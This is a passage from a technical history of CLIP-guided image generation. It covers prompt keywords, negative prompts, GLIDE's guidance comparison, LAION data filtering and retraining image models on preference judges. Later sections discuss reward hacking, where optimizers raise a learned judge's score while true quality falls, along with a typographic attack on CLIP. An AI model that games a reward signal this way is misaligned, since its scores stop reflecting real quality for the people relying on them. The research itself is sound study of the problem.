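The optimizer could also combine several meanings of a prompt in one picture. For "Fast Food", CLIPDraw drew hamburgers, a McDonald's logo and two joggers in a race. For "A painting of a starry night sky", it drew a night sky in a painterly style, as well as a painter and a canvas with swirls like those in Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*.

A toy calculation shows why a picture scores highest when it includes both meanings, though a person would settle on one. Suppose the text vector for "fast food" is $0.8\,a+0.6\,b$, where $a$ stands for burgers, $b$ stands for running, and the two are perpendicular vectors of length 1. A picture of burgers alone has the vector $a$ and scores 0.8. A picture of runners alone scores 0.6. A picture that combines them in the same proportions as the text scores 1. Frans and colleagues checked which words CLIP matched most closely with the finished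 drawing and found both "hamburger" and "jogging" among them.

### "Unreal Engine" and "trending on ArtStation"

CLIP learned which pictures tend to accompany which words, so it associated a word with more than the subject it names. CLIPDraw's picture for the Japanese word for "bicycle" looked like a screenshot of Google Maps, with a Japanese-like character in the corner. Users soon found words whose associations improved their pictures.

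The best-known style keyword was "rendered in unreal engine", which refers to software for building 3D video games. According to Charlie Snell's ML Berkeley essay, a user called @jbustter discovered in EleutherAI's Discord in spring 2021 that adding the phrase to a prompt made the pictures look much more realistic. Snell thought they looked more like edited photographs or video game scenes than like earlier VQGAN+CLIP art. Another user, @arankomatsuzaki, posted examples on Twitter, and within weeks people were combining the phrase with others, such as "trending on artstation" and "vray". ArtStation is a website where professional illustrators and game artists show their work, and V-Ray is a program for rendering 3D scenes.

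Snell's explanation is that CLIP had probably seen many game images with "rendered in Unreal Engine" in their captions, so matching the phrase meant reproducing what those images have in common, such as dramatic lighting and sharp detail. "Trending on ArtStation" describes an image's popularity rather than its appearance. But people mostly wrote it about polished work, so users could ask for polish indirectly by including it in a prompt.

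Nobody outside OpenAI could search CLIP's training captions to check this, but CLIPDraw supports part of it. CLIPDraw uses pen strokes instead of a trained image generator, so any change of style has to come from CLIP. Frans and colleagues used it to draw a cat from several descriptions, and the keywords changed the structure of the picture as well as its surface. "A drawing" gave a flat cartoon cat, mostly in outline. "3D rendered in Unreal Engine" gave complex lighting and a blur that varied with depth, and a "3D wireframe model" put the cat in perspective.

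Crowson and colleagues used Google's reverse image search to check whether their pictures resembled the work of painters named in the prompts. They made six pictures from prompts such as "a painting by" followed by an artist's name, and for each one the most similar image was a real painting by that artist. The pictures often lacked coherence, but the resemblance wasn't a quirk of CLIP's score. In informal tests, for which they published no measurements, rephrasing a prompt changed the overall quality of the pictures but not how well they matched the prompt.

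Punctuation could give the keywords a lot of weight. One prompt that Snell quotes describes a house on a hilltop at midnight and ends with "| artstation | unreal engine". If the notebook treated the vertical bars as separators between prompts of equal weight, the two keywords together had twice the weight of the whole scene description.

### Negative prompts

A negative prompt describes what the picture should not contain. Frans and colleagues gave each one a weight of 0.3, against 1 for the main prompt. With a single negative prompt, the optimizer maximizes

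$$s(x,t)-0.3\,s(x,n)$$

where $t$ is the main prompt and $n$ the negative one. They compared pairs of drawings that started from the same random strokes. Adding "Words and text" as a negative prompt for "Hashtag" left fewer words and brought in a group of faces like those on social media. Penalizing "many sailboats" left one boat in the middle of the picture. A purple and red torii gate, the entrance to a Japanese shrine, turned mainly green when they penalized "Purple" and "Red".

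Many other negative prompts had a negligible effect. Frans and colleagues looked for a negative prompt, such as "a low-quality drawing", that would improve every drawing, but didn't find one.

The formula suggests one reason. If $\hat t$ and $\hat n$ are the two text vectors scaled to length 1, and $\hat x$ is the scaled image vector, the objective is

$$\hat x\cdot\hat t-0.3\,\hat x\cdot\hat n=\hat x\cdot(\hat t-0.3\,\hat n)$$

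A negative prompt therefore has the same effect as slightly changing the text vector. The new vector can differ in direction from the old one by at most $\arcsin 0.3$, or about 17 degrees. By comparison, a picture with a CLIP score of 0.30 is still 73 degrees away from its text, and the optimizer never gets close to either vector.

This can't be the whole reason, since the same weight was enough to remove a fleet of sailboats. The wording probably mattered too. Captions often mention colours, writing and groups of boats, but people rarely caption a picture "a low-quality drawing", so CLIP would have had few examples of what that phrase looks like. "Trending on ArtStation" had the advantage that people did write it beside their pictures.

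### Editing, restarting and rewording

When keywords and negative prompts failed, users often edited a half-finished picture and restarted from it. A person can easily paint out a second sailboat, but the restarted run uses the same score, so if a second boat raised the cutouts' scores before, it still does. The edit is more likely to last if the next run is short or the composition has already settled.

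Rewording a prompt, unlike editing the picture, changes the text that CLIP scores the picture against. Researchers usually improve results by changing the algorithm or the training data, but Crowson and colleagues found that their users strongly preferred to change the prompt and try again. A user who runs ten versions of a prompt and keeps the best picture is also running a search, but judges the results by their own taste. They can spot written words, duplicate boats and stray joggers at a glance, though every attempt requires a full run. Finding wording that helps can also take patience. Months passed between CLIP's release and the discovery that "unreal engine" improved results. The users Crowson and colleagues spoke to overwhelmingly described the process as a person and an AI making art together.

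## Noise-trained CLIP and the move to classifier-free guidance

In December 2021 OpenAI published GLIDE, the closest thing in the period to a controlled test of CLIP guidance. Nichol and colleagues trained one diffusion model that takes a caption as input, then steered it either with gradients from a CLIP model or with classifier-free guidance, which uses no second model. The generator and the rating procedure stayed the same, so differences between the pictures had to come from the guidance.

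### Two ways to steer one generator

GLIDE's main model has 3.5 billion parameters and draws pictures 64 pixels square, which another diffusion model enlarges to 256. Write $c$ for the caption, $\varnothing$ for an empty caption and $\gamma$ for the guidance scale. CLIP guidance again moves the mean at each step, but the diffusion model now receives the caption as well:

$$\hat\mu=\mu_\theta(x_t\mid c)+\gamma\,\Sigma_\theta(x_t\mid c)\,\nabla_{x_t}\big(f(x_t)\cdot g(c)\big)$$

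Classifier-free guidance changes the noise prediction instead:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\varnothing)+\gamma\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\varnothing)\big)$$

In Crowson's programs the generator had no text input, so CLIP was its only link to the prompt. GLIDE's generator takes the caption as input, and CLIP only strengthens the caption's influence on the image.

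Classifier-free guidance runs the same network twice, with and without the caption, and amplifies the difference between the two predictions. Suppose the network predicts noise of 0.50 for one colour value with the caption and 0.40 without it. At a scale of 3, the program uses 0.40 + 3 × 0.10 = 0.70. Scale values aren't comparable between the two methods, because no guidance corresponds to a scale of 0 in the CLIP formula and 1 in the classifier-free one.

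For classifier-free guidance to work, the network must also learn to generate images without a caption. Nichol and colleagues trained GLIDE further with 20% of the captions blanked out. Ho and Salimans, who invented the method, had reported in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that blanking 10% or 20% of the labels worked about equally well and that 50% was consistently worse. Running the network twice at every step makes sampling slower, but there is no second model to train.

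### Training CLIP on noisy images

For the CLIP side of the comparison, OpenAI trained a noised CLIP, which the notebook programmers had lacked. Its image encoder receives a noisy image and the diffusion step number, but the matching task is the same as the original CLIP's. The encoder takes images 64 pixels square and divides them into patches 4 pixels wide. Half of the training data came from the original CLIP's dataset and half from DALL-E's. Training ran for 390,000 iterations of about 32,000 pairs each, or more than 12 billion pairs counting repeats, followed by 30,000 iterations on a broader set of internet images.

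An appendix compares this approach with Crowson's notebook. The notebook used the public CLIP, random distortions and perceptual penalties to guide a 256-pixel ImageNet diffusion model. Nichol and colleagues used a smaller noised CLIP, trained on the same data as the original, to guide a 64-pixel ImageNet model. Because the ImageNet model needs a category as input, they gave it a random one at every step. They used no distortions or extra penalties, kept the guidance scale at 15 throughout, and enlarged the results with GLIDE's second model. They judged the pictures at least as good as the notebook's.

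This supports their suspicion that the public CLIP made the notebooks' tricks necessary. But the two programs also used different generators, and only one finished with OpenAI's enlarging model, which could have improved the texture by itself. The comparison consists of example pictures, without ratings.

Measurements with ordinary classifiers support the same conclusion. *GradCheck* (2024) compared guidance by a robust classifier, which can handle noisy images, with guidance by a non-robust one. With the robust classifier, the share of images classified as the intended category was over 80 percentage points higher, and the FID was 100 points lower. The first figure is less independent than the second because the guiding classifier also assigned the categories. Smoothing the non-robust classifier's gradients with Adam made them steadier but barely changed either measure, so step-to-step variation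 in the gradients wasn't the only problem in that experiment.

### CLIP scores and human ratings

Nichol and colleagues first compared the two kinds of guidance with automatic measures, using captions from COCO. They raised each guidance scale step by step and plotted the measures that improved against those that got worse.

Classifier-free guidance gave nearly the best available trade-off in two of the plots. One compared FID with the Inception score, which is high when an image classifier can label the pictures confidently and they cover many categories. The other compared the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones with the share of real pictures that resemble generated ones. CLIP guidance did better in the third plot, of CLIP score against FID, where it could raise the CLIP score much further.

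The GLIDE paper suggests that the third plot may show CLIP guidance "finding adversarial examples for the evaluation CLIP model", rather than making pictures that match their captions better. OpenAI's public ViT-B/16 computed the scores, while a larger, noise-trained CLIP model supplied the gradients. ViT-B/16 was therefore held out in the strict sense. However, the two models had learned the same task, partly from the same pictures, so a pattern that falsely raised one model's score could well do the same to the other's.

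More automatic measurement couldn't settle this. FID and the Inception score don't take the caption into account, so they can't show whether a picture matches it. The CLIP score does, but it was the measure in doubt. The researchers therefore showed people pairs of pictures and asked which looked more realistic or which better matched the caption. A tie counted as half a win for each side. They first used ratings to find the best scale for each method, 2.0 for CLIP guidance and 3.0 for classifier-free guidance, then collected 1,000 comparisons for each question and converted the results to Elo ratings, the system used for chess players:

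| Guidance | Realism | Match with caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| CLIP | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| Classifier-free | 82.7 | 110.9 |

An Elo difference translates into an expected share of wins:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

By this formula, classifier-free guidance would beat CLIP guidance in 71% of comparisons for realism and 62% for caption match. The raters' judgments of caption match contradicted the CLIP score, which is supposed to measure it.

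CLIP guidance still had some benefit. Based on the ratings, it would win 69% of comparisons with the unguided model for caption match, but only 52% for realism. So part of the rise in CLIP score corresponded to an improvement people could see, but the score exaggerated its size. The ratings don't show what caused the rest of the rise. It may have been invisible patterns, as the researchers suspected, or visible changes that people didn't want, such as the written words and extra sailboats that CLIPDraw produced. Nobody seems to have examined the pictures to find out.

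These ratings used prompts from COCO, whose captions describe everyday photographs, while notebook users mostly wanted paintings and fantasy scenes. The ratings also don't cover VQGAN+CLIP, which raters in Crowson and colleagues' small evaluation preferred to GLIDE's public version.

In a separate set of ratings, classifier-free guidance raised GLIDE's scores more than making the model over ten times larger did. A 300-million-parameter model with guidance scored 28.2 for realism and 70.9 for caption match, while the 3.5-billion-parameter model without guidance scored −23.9 and −27.1.

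### No gradient through a judge

Classifier-free guidance has a classifier hidden in it, at least on paper. Bayes' rule turns a generator's probabilities into a probability for the caption:

$$p(c\mid x_t)\propto\frac{p(x_t\mid c)}{p(x_t)}$$

A picture scores well by this measure if it is much more likely with the caption than without. If the network's two noise predictions were exact, their difference would be $-\sigma$ times the gradient of the logarithm of this measure, where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. The method would then be classifier guidance, using a classifier derived from the generator itself.

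Real predictions are only estimates, and the difference between two such estimates is in general not the gradient of any classifier. Ho and Salimans make this point in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* and conclude that their method cannot be interpreted as a gradient-based adversarial attack on a classifier. They also admit that there was no guarantee the method would work, because classifiers derived from generators are often worse than ones trained to classify, so they had to test it by experiment.

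A plausible reason classifier-free guidance works so well is that both noise predictions come from a network trained on real pictures, whereas a CLIP gradient can include changes that no photograph contains. If the network treats a chessboard pattern as noise both with and without the caption, subtracting one prediction from the other cancels the pattern. The remaining difference is mainly the caption's effect on the picture, such as the shape of an ear or the colour of a sky.

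### What a high scale still does

Pictures can nevertheless go wrong without an outside judge. On ImageNet at 64 pixels, Ho and Salimans measured the following, with their guidance strengths converted to the scale used for GLIDE:

| Guidance scale | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (none) | 1.80 | 53.7 |
| 1.1 | 1.55 | 66.1 |
| 2.0 | 12.6 | 170.1 |
| 5.0 | 26.22 | 260.2 |

A little guidance improved both the Inception score and the FID. With more guidance, the FID became about 17 times worse than at its best, while the Inception score, which is computed with a classifier, kept rising. The two measures diverged even though no classifier gradients were used to generate the pictures. Strongly guided pictures had saturated colours and were less varied.

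Human ratings can miss the loss of variety from guidance because a rater sees only two pictures at a time. GLIDE had its best FID at a guidance scale of 1.5, but raters preferred a scale of 3. Guidance also exaggerates the model's existing associations with a caption. When Nichol and colleagues prompted GLIDE's public version with "a religious place", it tended to generate church-like buildings, and more so with classifier-free guidance.

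The saturated colours come from the same out-of-range values that Disco Diffusion's saturation penalty was meant to correct. At Google, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, found that high classifier-free scales also push the clean-image estimate past the limits of −1 and 1. The arithmetic is easy to follow in the example above, where guidance raised a noise prediction from 0.50 to 0.70. If the noise has a strength of 0.9, the estimate for that colour value falls by

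$$\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{1-0.9^2}}\times 0.20\approx 0.41$$

which is a fifth of the whole range, and the next step starts from the result. Over many steps, the run can break down altogether.

Clipping every value to the range from $-1$ to $1$ prevented blank images but left the colours too strong. The researchers got better results with dynamic thresholding, which takes a high percentile $q$ of the absolute values in the estimate. If $q$ is above 1, the program clips all values to the range from $-q$ to $q$, then divides them by $q$. With $q=1.5$, values of 0.6, 1.2 and 2 become 0.4, 0.8 and 1, so the 1.2 no longer ends up at the limit.

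Strong classifier-free guidance still causes visible faults. Stable Diffusion's default scale was 7.5, and in davidyat.es' *stable diffusion* (2022), written in the week after the model's release, a user warns that higher values sometimes look "crude or overcooked". Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, still found saturated colours and unrealistic artifacts at high scales, and tested their remedy on several versions of Stable Diffusion up to 3.5. They blame redundant information that builds up from step to step in the picture's broad, slowly varying parts. *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical introduction, lists two more faults of strong guidance: overall brightness that drifts, and a push towards one attribute that disturbs others. The corrections it recommends include dynamic thresholding and a limit on guidance late in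 the run, and none involves going back to CLIP gradients.

Classifier-free guidance therefore avoids one failure, in which the gradient exploits weaknesses in a separate scoring model such as CLIP. It still exaggerates the prompt's influence, and too much exaggeration ruins the image, but this damage is easy to see, unlike a pattern that only CLIP responds to.

### CLIP as Stable Diffusion's text encoder

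Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder but not its image encoder. According to the *Stable Diffusion v1 Model Card*, the text encoder comes from OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and, with its weights fixed, turns the prompt into vectors for the diffusion model. The model uses classifier-free guidance for steering, and training dropped 10% of the captions to support it, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card*.

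Some users still wanted to use CLIP's gradient. Hugging Face's *Custom Pipelines*, a collection of community programs, includes one by Suraj Patil that adds CLIP guidance to every step of Stable Diffusion. Its example combines classifier-free guidance at a scale of 7.5 with CLIP guidance at a scale of 100, and turns off the random cutouts. The program needs about 12 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 6.9 for Stable Diffusion alone. According to the page, the pictures tend to be better than without CLIP, but it gives no measurements.

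Stability AI offered the same option on DreamStudio, its image-generation website. Both showcase pictures in Stability AI's *DreamStudio beta Updates 1-Dec 22* (2022) are labelled as made with CLIP guidance. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) labels one picture "CLIP Guidance ON" and two others "CLIP off". The posts show that the option existed, but not that it helped, because the prompts all differ.

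There was already doubt that CLIP was the best text encoder. For Imagen, Google's image model, Saharia and colleagues compared it with T5-XXL, a language model trained only on text. The two gave similar FIDs and CLIP scores on COCO captions. But on 200 harder prompts, which tested such things as counting, position and written words, people preferred the T5 pictures in all 11 categories, so raters again saw a difference that the automatic scores had not shown. Size may account for much of the advantage, since T5-XXL has 4.6 billion parameters, far more than CLIP's text encoder, and larger text encoders gave better pictures throughout the study. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, describes Imagen as simpler in design than OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which depended on CLIP much more heavily.

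### CLIP vectors in DALL-E 2

DALL-E 2 uses CLIP's image vector as a plan for the picture. As described by Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, it works in two stages. A network called the prior takes the caption and generates a CLIP image vector that would suit it. A diffusion model, the decoder, then draws a picture from that vector. If $x$ is the picture, $y$ the caption and $z$ the image vector, then

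$$P(x\mid y)=P(x\mid z,y)\,P(z\mid y)$$

The prior generates two vectors and keeps the one with the higher dot product with CLIP's text vector. This still optimizes against CLIP, but only by choosing between two candidates, without using a gradient.

Raters comparing DALL-E 2 with GLIDE preferred DALL-E 2 about half the time for realism (48.9%), slightly less often for matching the caption (45.3%) and much more often for variety (70.5%). Raising the guidance scale in GLIDE made camera angles, colours and sizes converge. In DALL-E 2, the prior has already fixed the content, so guiding the decoder mostly improves things like lighting and shadow.

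One of their experiments shows that CLIP's image vector contains much more information than its score. They took a photograph of an apple with the word "iPod" on it, a typographic attack like those OpenAI had described the year before. CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 99.98% and the apple 0.02%. When the decoder drew new pictures from the same image vector, it drew apples and never an iPod. The vector still encoded the apple, and only the comparison with the text vectors had hidden it.

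DALL-E 2 was worse than GLIDE at drawing "a red cube on top of a blue cube", and when its decoder redrew existing pictures, it often swapped the colours of objects. It also often misspelled words in its images. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that CLIP's vector doesn't clearly record which property belongs to which object, or how a word is spelled. If so, CLIP guidance couldn't have reliably corrected those mistakes either.

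### Ranking and filtering

CLIP can also rank finished pictures, which gives it less influence than guidance does because it can only choose from what the generator has already made. OpenAI had reranked the first DALL-E's pictures this way, and Nichol and colleagues compared GLIDE with DALL-E both with and without reranking. At one of DALL-E's two settings, reranking cut GLIDE's share of wins for caption match from 80% to 69%. For realism, GLIDE's share rose from 84% to 87%, so reranking didn't help DALL-E there. CLIP guidance had likewise improved caption match but hardly improved realism.

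The largest use of the CLIP score was in selecting training data. For *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) started with about 50 billion pictures from the web and their accompanying text. They scored each pair with OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 and discarded English pairs below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26, which removed around 90% and left 5.85 billion. Crowson was a co-author. The choice of cut-off varied between datasets. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) records 0.3 for an earlier LAION collection, while DataComp kept the best-scoring 30% of its pairs.

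Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, including images selected for their looks. The LAION team selected one such set, of 120 million images, using a simple estimator that predicts attractiveness from CLIP's image embedding. CLIP therefore influenced the model's training data, even when images were generated without CLIP guidance. Filtering can favour images that contain the text of their own captions, but it can't create adversarial images.

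The LAION team also used CLIP's vectors to look for illegal images, and warned that automatic filters would miss some. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that people later found links to suspected child sexual abuse material in the collection, and that LAION released a cleaned version of about 5.5 billion pairs in 2024.

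## What the period showed about optimizing against a learned judge

A CLIP score can rise because the picture improved or because the optimizer found something that CLIP wrongly rewards, and the score alone can't show which. One check is a held-out judge, meaning one that wasn't used to make the picture. Liu and colleagues used this check when they tested FuseDream, their program for searching BigGAN with CLIP, on 30,000 COCO captions.

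### Two judges, opposite rankings

The test, called R-precision, measures how often a judge picks a picture's true caption over 99 unrelated ones, so random guessing would score 1%. Liu and colleagues used both CLIP and an older retrieval model as judges. The generators they tested included AttnGAN and DM-GAN, which had been trained on COCO to score well with that retrieval model.

| Pictures | Judge used in making them | Right caption, CLIP | Right caption, retrieval model |
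|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | none | 82.8% | 68.6% |
| AttnGAN | retrieval model | 65.7% | 83.0% |
| DM-GAN | retrieval model | 65.5% | 91.9% |
| Big Sleep | CLIP | 91.9% | 28.8% |
| FuseDream, 256 pixels, k = 5 | CLIP | 96.4% | 65.6% |
| FuseDream, 256 pixels, k = 10 | CLIP | 98.5% | 66.1% |
| FuseDream, 512 pixels, k = 5 | CLIP | 98.4% | 63.7% |
| FuseDream, 512 pixels, k = 10 | CLIP | 98.4% | 63.8% |

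Every program in the table scores higher than real photographs on the judge that helped make its pictures and lower than them on the other judge. FuseDream scores far higher than DM-GAN at matching captions under CLIP, but far lower under the retrieval model. These rankings can't both be right, so a program's score from the judge it optimized is poor evidence that it beats a rival.

Generated pictures can score higher than the photographs even if the optimizer didn't exploit a weakness. A photograph of a street contains dozens of things that its caption leaves out, while a generated picture may show little besides what the caption names, so its caption is easier to pick. The test is also fairly easy because the other 99 captions are unrelated, so a picture can pass by showing the right main subject, even if the details are wrong or the drawing is poor.

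How well the gains carried over to the other judge varied widely. On the retrieval model, FuseDream's best version reached 96% of the photographs' result, while Big Sleep reached only 42%. DM-GAN reached 79% of the photographs' result on CLIP. Optimizing against CLIP could therefore produce pictures that a different model also matched to their captions, if the search was good enough. Expanding the search further added little. When Liu and colleagues raised $k$, the number of starting latents that FuseDream combines, from 5 to 10 at 256 pixels, the CLIP result rose by 2.0 points and the retrieval result by 0.5, less than the variation between repeated tests.

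Both judges are models, and the retrieval model picks the wrong caption for almost a third of real photographs. It was also trained on COCO, which favours the two programs trained on the same dataset and counts against Big Sleep's painterly pictures. Flaws in CLIP may therefore explain only part of Big Sleep's 63-point gap.

### Human ratings of VQGAN+CLIP

Crowson and colleagues asked people to score, from 1 to 5, how well each picture matched its prompt. The comparison covered 12 prompts and four programs.

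| Program | Parameters | Picture shown | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN+CLIP | 227 million | First attempt | 4.6 |
| Small GLIDE, CLIP guidance | 941 million | Best of five | 3.3 |
| minDALL-E | 1.3 billion | Best of five | 2.7 |
| Small GLIDE, classifier-free guidance | 783 million | Best of five | 2.3 |

VQGAN+CLIP had the highest average on 11 of the 12 prompts, even though its rivals had the advantage of images chosen from five attempts. On the remaining prompt, GLIDE with CLIP guidance won 5.0 to 4.7. The paper doesn't give the number of raters, but all 48 averages in its table are multiples of one sixth, rounded to one decimal, which suggests that there were six.

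A gap of 1.3 points is large even with six raters, but the comparison favours VQGAN+CLIP in several ways. The team chose the prompts without knowing how the programs would handle them, but drew on long experience with such models. Their examples lean heavily towards art, such as "pickled eggs, tempera on wood". The rivals were small public models, because the makers of DALL-E and GLIDE had refused the team access to the full versions, which have 12 billion and 5 billion parameters. Raters were also told to rate a poor picture that matched the prompt above a good picture that didn't. The ratings therefore mainly measure how well the pictures match the prompts, which VQGAN+CLIP optimizes, and are weak evidence of picture quality.

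These ratings also seem to contradict OpenAI's own ratings of GLIDE. Crowson's raters preferred GLIDE with CLIP guidance to GLIDE with classifier-free guidance by a full point, whereas OpenAI's raters preferred classifier-free guidance for both realism and caption match. OpenAI tested its full model on captions of everyday photographs, which that model had been trained to generate. The small public model was much weaker at art. Given a prompt for rice farming by Hokusai, it produced photographs of rice fields, which Crowson and colleagues marked down because they had nothing in common with Hokusai's work. Classifier-free guidance can only amplify what the generator already associates with a caption, so it couldn't supply a style the generator hadn't learned, but a CLIP gradient could. This explanation fits both results, though nobody has tested it by giving the full GLIDE the same 12 prompts.

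The ratings are evidence against the idea that the optimizer mostly exploited CLIP. With random views of the image, a good generator and a penalty on the latent, a few hundred steps of optimizing the CLIP score produced pictures that people rated as a close match to the text.

### Training image models on human preferences

CLIP learned from captions, but since 2023 many researchers have used judges trained on people's choices between pictures, and have retrained the image model itself on the judges' scores. In 2026, training on such a judge alone often gave disappointing results. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter image model, on one preference judge at a time. At best, the retrained model's pictures were about as good as the original's. The judge's score kept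 rising, while quality soon levelled off and then fell.

A preference judge gives each picture a number $r$. For two pictures $A$ and $B$ made from the same prompt, it predicts that people will choose $A$ with probability

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

When one picture scores 1 point higher than another, the predicted chance that a person will choose it is 73%. Training adjusts the judge so that the pictures people chose score higher than the ones they rejected. Like CLIP's training, this constrains only the scores of pictures that resemble those in the data.

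Ban and colleagues used two judges, the public model PickScore and one they trained on about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where people compare pictures without knowing which models made them. In each round of training, FLUX.2-dev made 24 pictures for each of 48 prompts, and an update then made the higher-scoring pictures more likely. Afterwards, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 compared the retrained model's pictures with the original's on 1,000 prompts. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

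| Target of training | Preferred to the original, Gemini | Preferred to the original, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Arena judge | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| PickScore | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| Checklist of requested content | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| PickScore, HPSv2 and the CLIP score, plus tests of objects and lettering | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Arena judge with two kinds of checklist | 64.2% | 56.1% |

These figures slightly overstate how well every method did, because the researchers saved five versions from each run and reported the one Gemini rated best. With a single preference judge, the pictures increasingly left out things the prompt had asked for. Ban and colleagues attribute this to using one number for everything, which lets a gain in beauty make up for a missing object. The effect was worse on Ideogram-4, which was a stronger model before retraining. Gemini preferred the retrained model's pictures only 26.6%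 of the time with the Arena judge and 33.4% with PickScore.

Gemini and GPT-5.4 are also learned judges, and they differ on which preference judge was the better target, much as CLIP and the retrieval model differed on FuseDream and DM-GAN. People voted only on models trained with the combined method, so the evidence that preference training alone fails comes from AI judges. Each experiment was also run only once.

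Hong, Kao and colleagues found a similar result in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using a much smaller model, Janus-Pro, and a wider set of measurements. Training on HPS, a preference judge made by fine-tuning CLIP, raised the HPS score and another measure of beauty, but lowered measures of whether the right objects were present and whether the picture matched the prompt. Training on an object detector did roughly the reverse. The HPS-trained model produced bright, oversaturated colours, while the detector-trained model produced plain scenes with one central object. Every version produced impossible shapes, such as duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head.

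To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures in which one picture had a visible flaw of this kind and the other didn't. HPS gave the flawless picture the higher score in 53% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. ImageReward, a preference judge built on a different image-text model called BLIP, reached 68% with ties counted as half. A widely used predictor of beauty reached only 42%, so it scored the flawed picture higher more often than not. Training against judges like these therefore puts little pressure on an image generator to remove flaws such as a third arm.

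The benefit also depended on the model. After training on HPS, the 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro rose from 0.36 to 0.45 in GPT-4o's realism ratings, while the 7-billion-parameter version fell from 0.55 to 0.47. Together with Ideogram-4's poor result, this suggests that a preference judge can help a weak image model and harm a strong one, though two model families are too few to be sure.

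Other recent work describes similar faults. In *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), a model trained for 500 steps on HPSv3, a later version of HPS, was given a prompt for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. It added a person the prompt didn't mention, and the picture still scored highly. *CAST* (2026) argues that PickScore has become too insensitive for strong models. Across 307,772 pictures from four of them, the average PickScore of each model lay between 0.887 and 0.907, and individual scores varied by less than 5% of the average. This narrow spread is weaker evidence than it looks, because training methods usually rescale the scores before using them. PickScore's usefulness depends on whether the small differences that remain match people's preferences, which the spread doesn't measure.

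Some training also improves results on measures it didn't optimize. *Z-Reward* (2026) reports that people in a blind evaluation preferred the model trained on its judge by a net 41.3% (wins minus losses). *ReCAST* (2026) scored retrained models with four held-out judges. Training for legible text raised the average score from all four judges above the original model's, but training on an object test with a standard method lowered it for three of the four.

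### How true quality rises and falls

The pattern Ban and colleagues found, in which the judge's score climbs while quality peaks and then declines, had first been measured carefully in language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more quality ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a judge with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller judges, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against a small judge and tracked the gold model's score.

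They expressed the amount of optimization as $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting point. One way to optimize is to draw $n$ answers and keep the one that the small judge scores highest. Another is reinforcement learning, which retrains the model. The gold score $R$ followed a different curve for each:

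$$R_{\text{best of }n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

In both, $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly it turns into a loss. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak for best-of-$n$ at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. For this method, $d^2=\log n-(n-1)/n$, so it is possible to work out how many answers it takes to get there. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$:

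| Answers drawn | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers, and the decline appears only with thousands. Gao and colleagues settled on their formula using data from no more than 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results well when they went up to 60,000. Larger judges and judges trained on more comparisons withstood optimization better. Ban and colleagues found the same with pictures. Their retrained model won 53.7% of comparisons with a judge trained on 10,000 votes and 64.2% with one trained on the full set.

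A learned judge can also quickly stop being useful for choosing among finished pictures. *Flash-BoN* (2026) used ImageReward to select outputs from a video model. The average score of the selected outputs rose from 0.33 to about 1.22 in the first batch, then hardly changed for the rest of a five-minute search. ImageReward gave every later candidate nearly the same score, so it could no longer guide the choice.

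Gao and colleagues consider four ways a judge's score can rise more than true quality does, and use two of them to explain the shape of their curves. One of the four is random noise. If the score is the true quality plus independent random error, and both vary equally, about half of any gain in the score is real. This kind of noise makes quality improve more slowly than the score suggests, but never makes it fall. When quality does fall, the most likely cause is that optimization has produced outputs unlike anything in the judge's training data. For example, a judge may have learned to score longer answers higher because the longer answers in its training data were better.

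OpenAI's raters found that CLIP guidance made GLIDE's images match their captions better, but by less than the CLIP scores suggested. Noise could explain that gap. The second explanation is a better fit for the BigGAN example, in which the image's score for "a photo of a cat" rose but the image still showed a dog.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same rise and fall in methods that learn directly from preferences, without training a separate judge. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never found an exact rule for how the amount of preference data changes the curve. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which studied judges of creative writing, is the most relevant to CLIP. It found that judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed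 set of examples but often worse as training targets. Similarly, CLIP in 2021 could sort photographs very well but gave a misleading gradient.

### Writing that misled a judge

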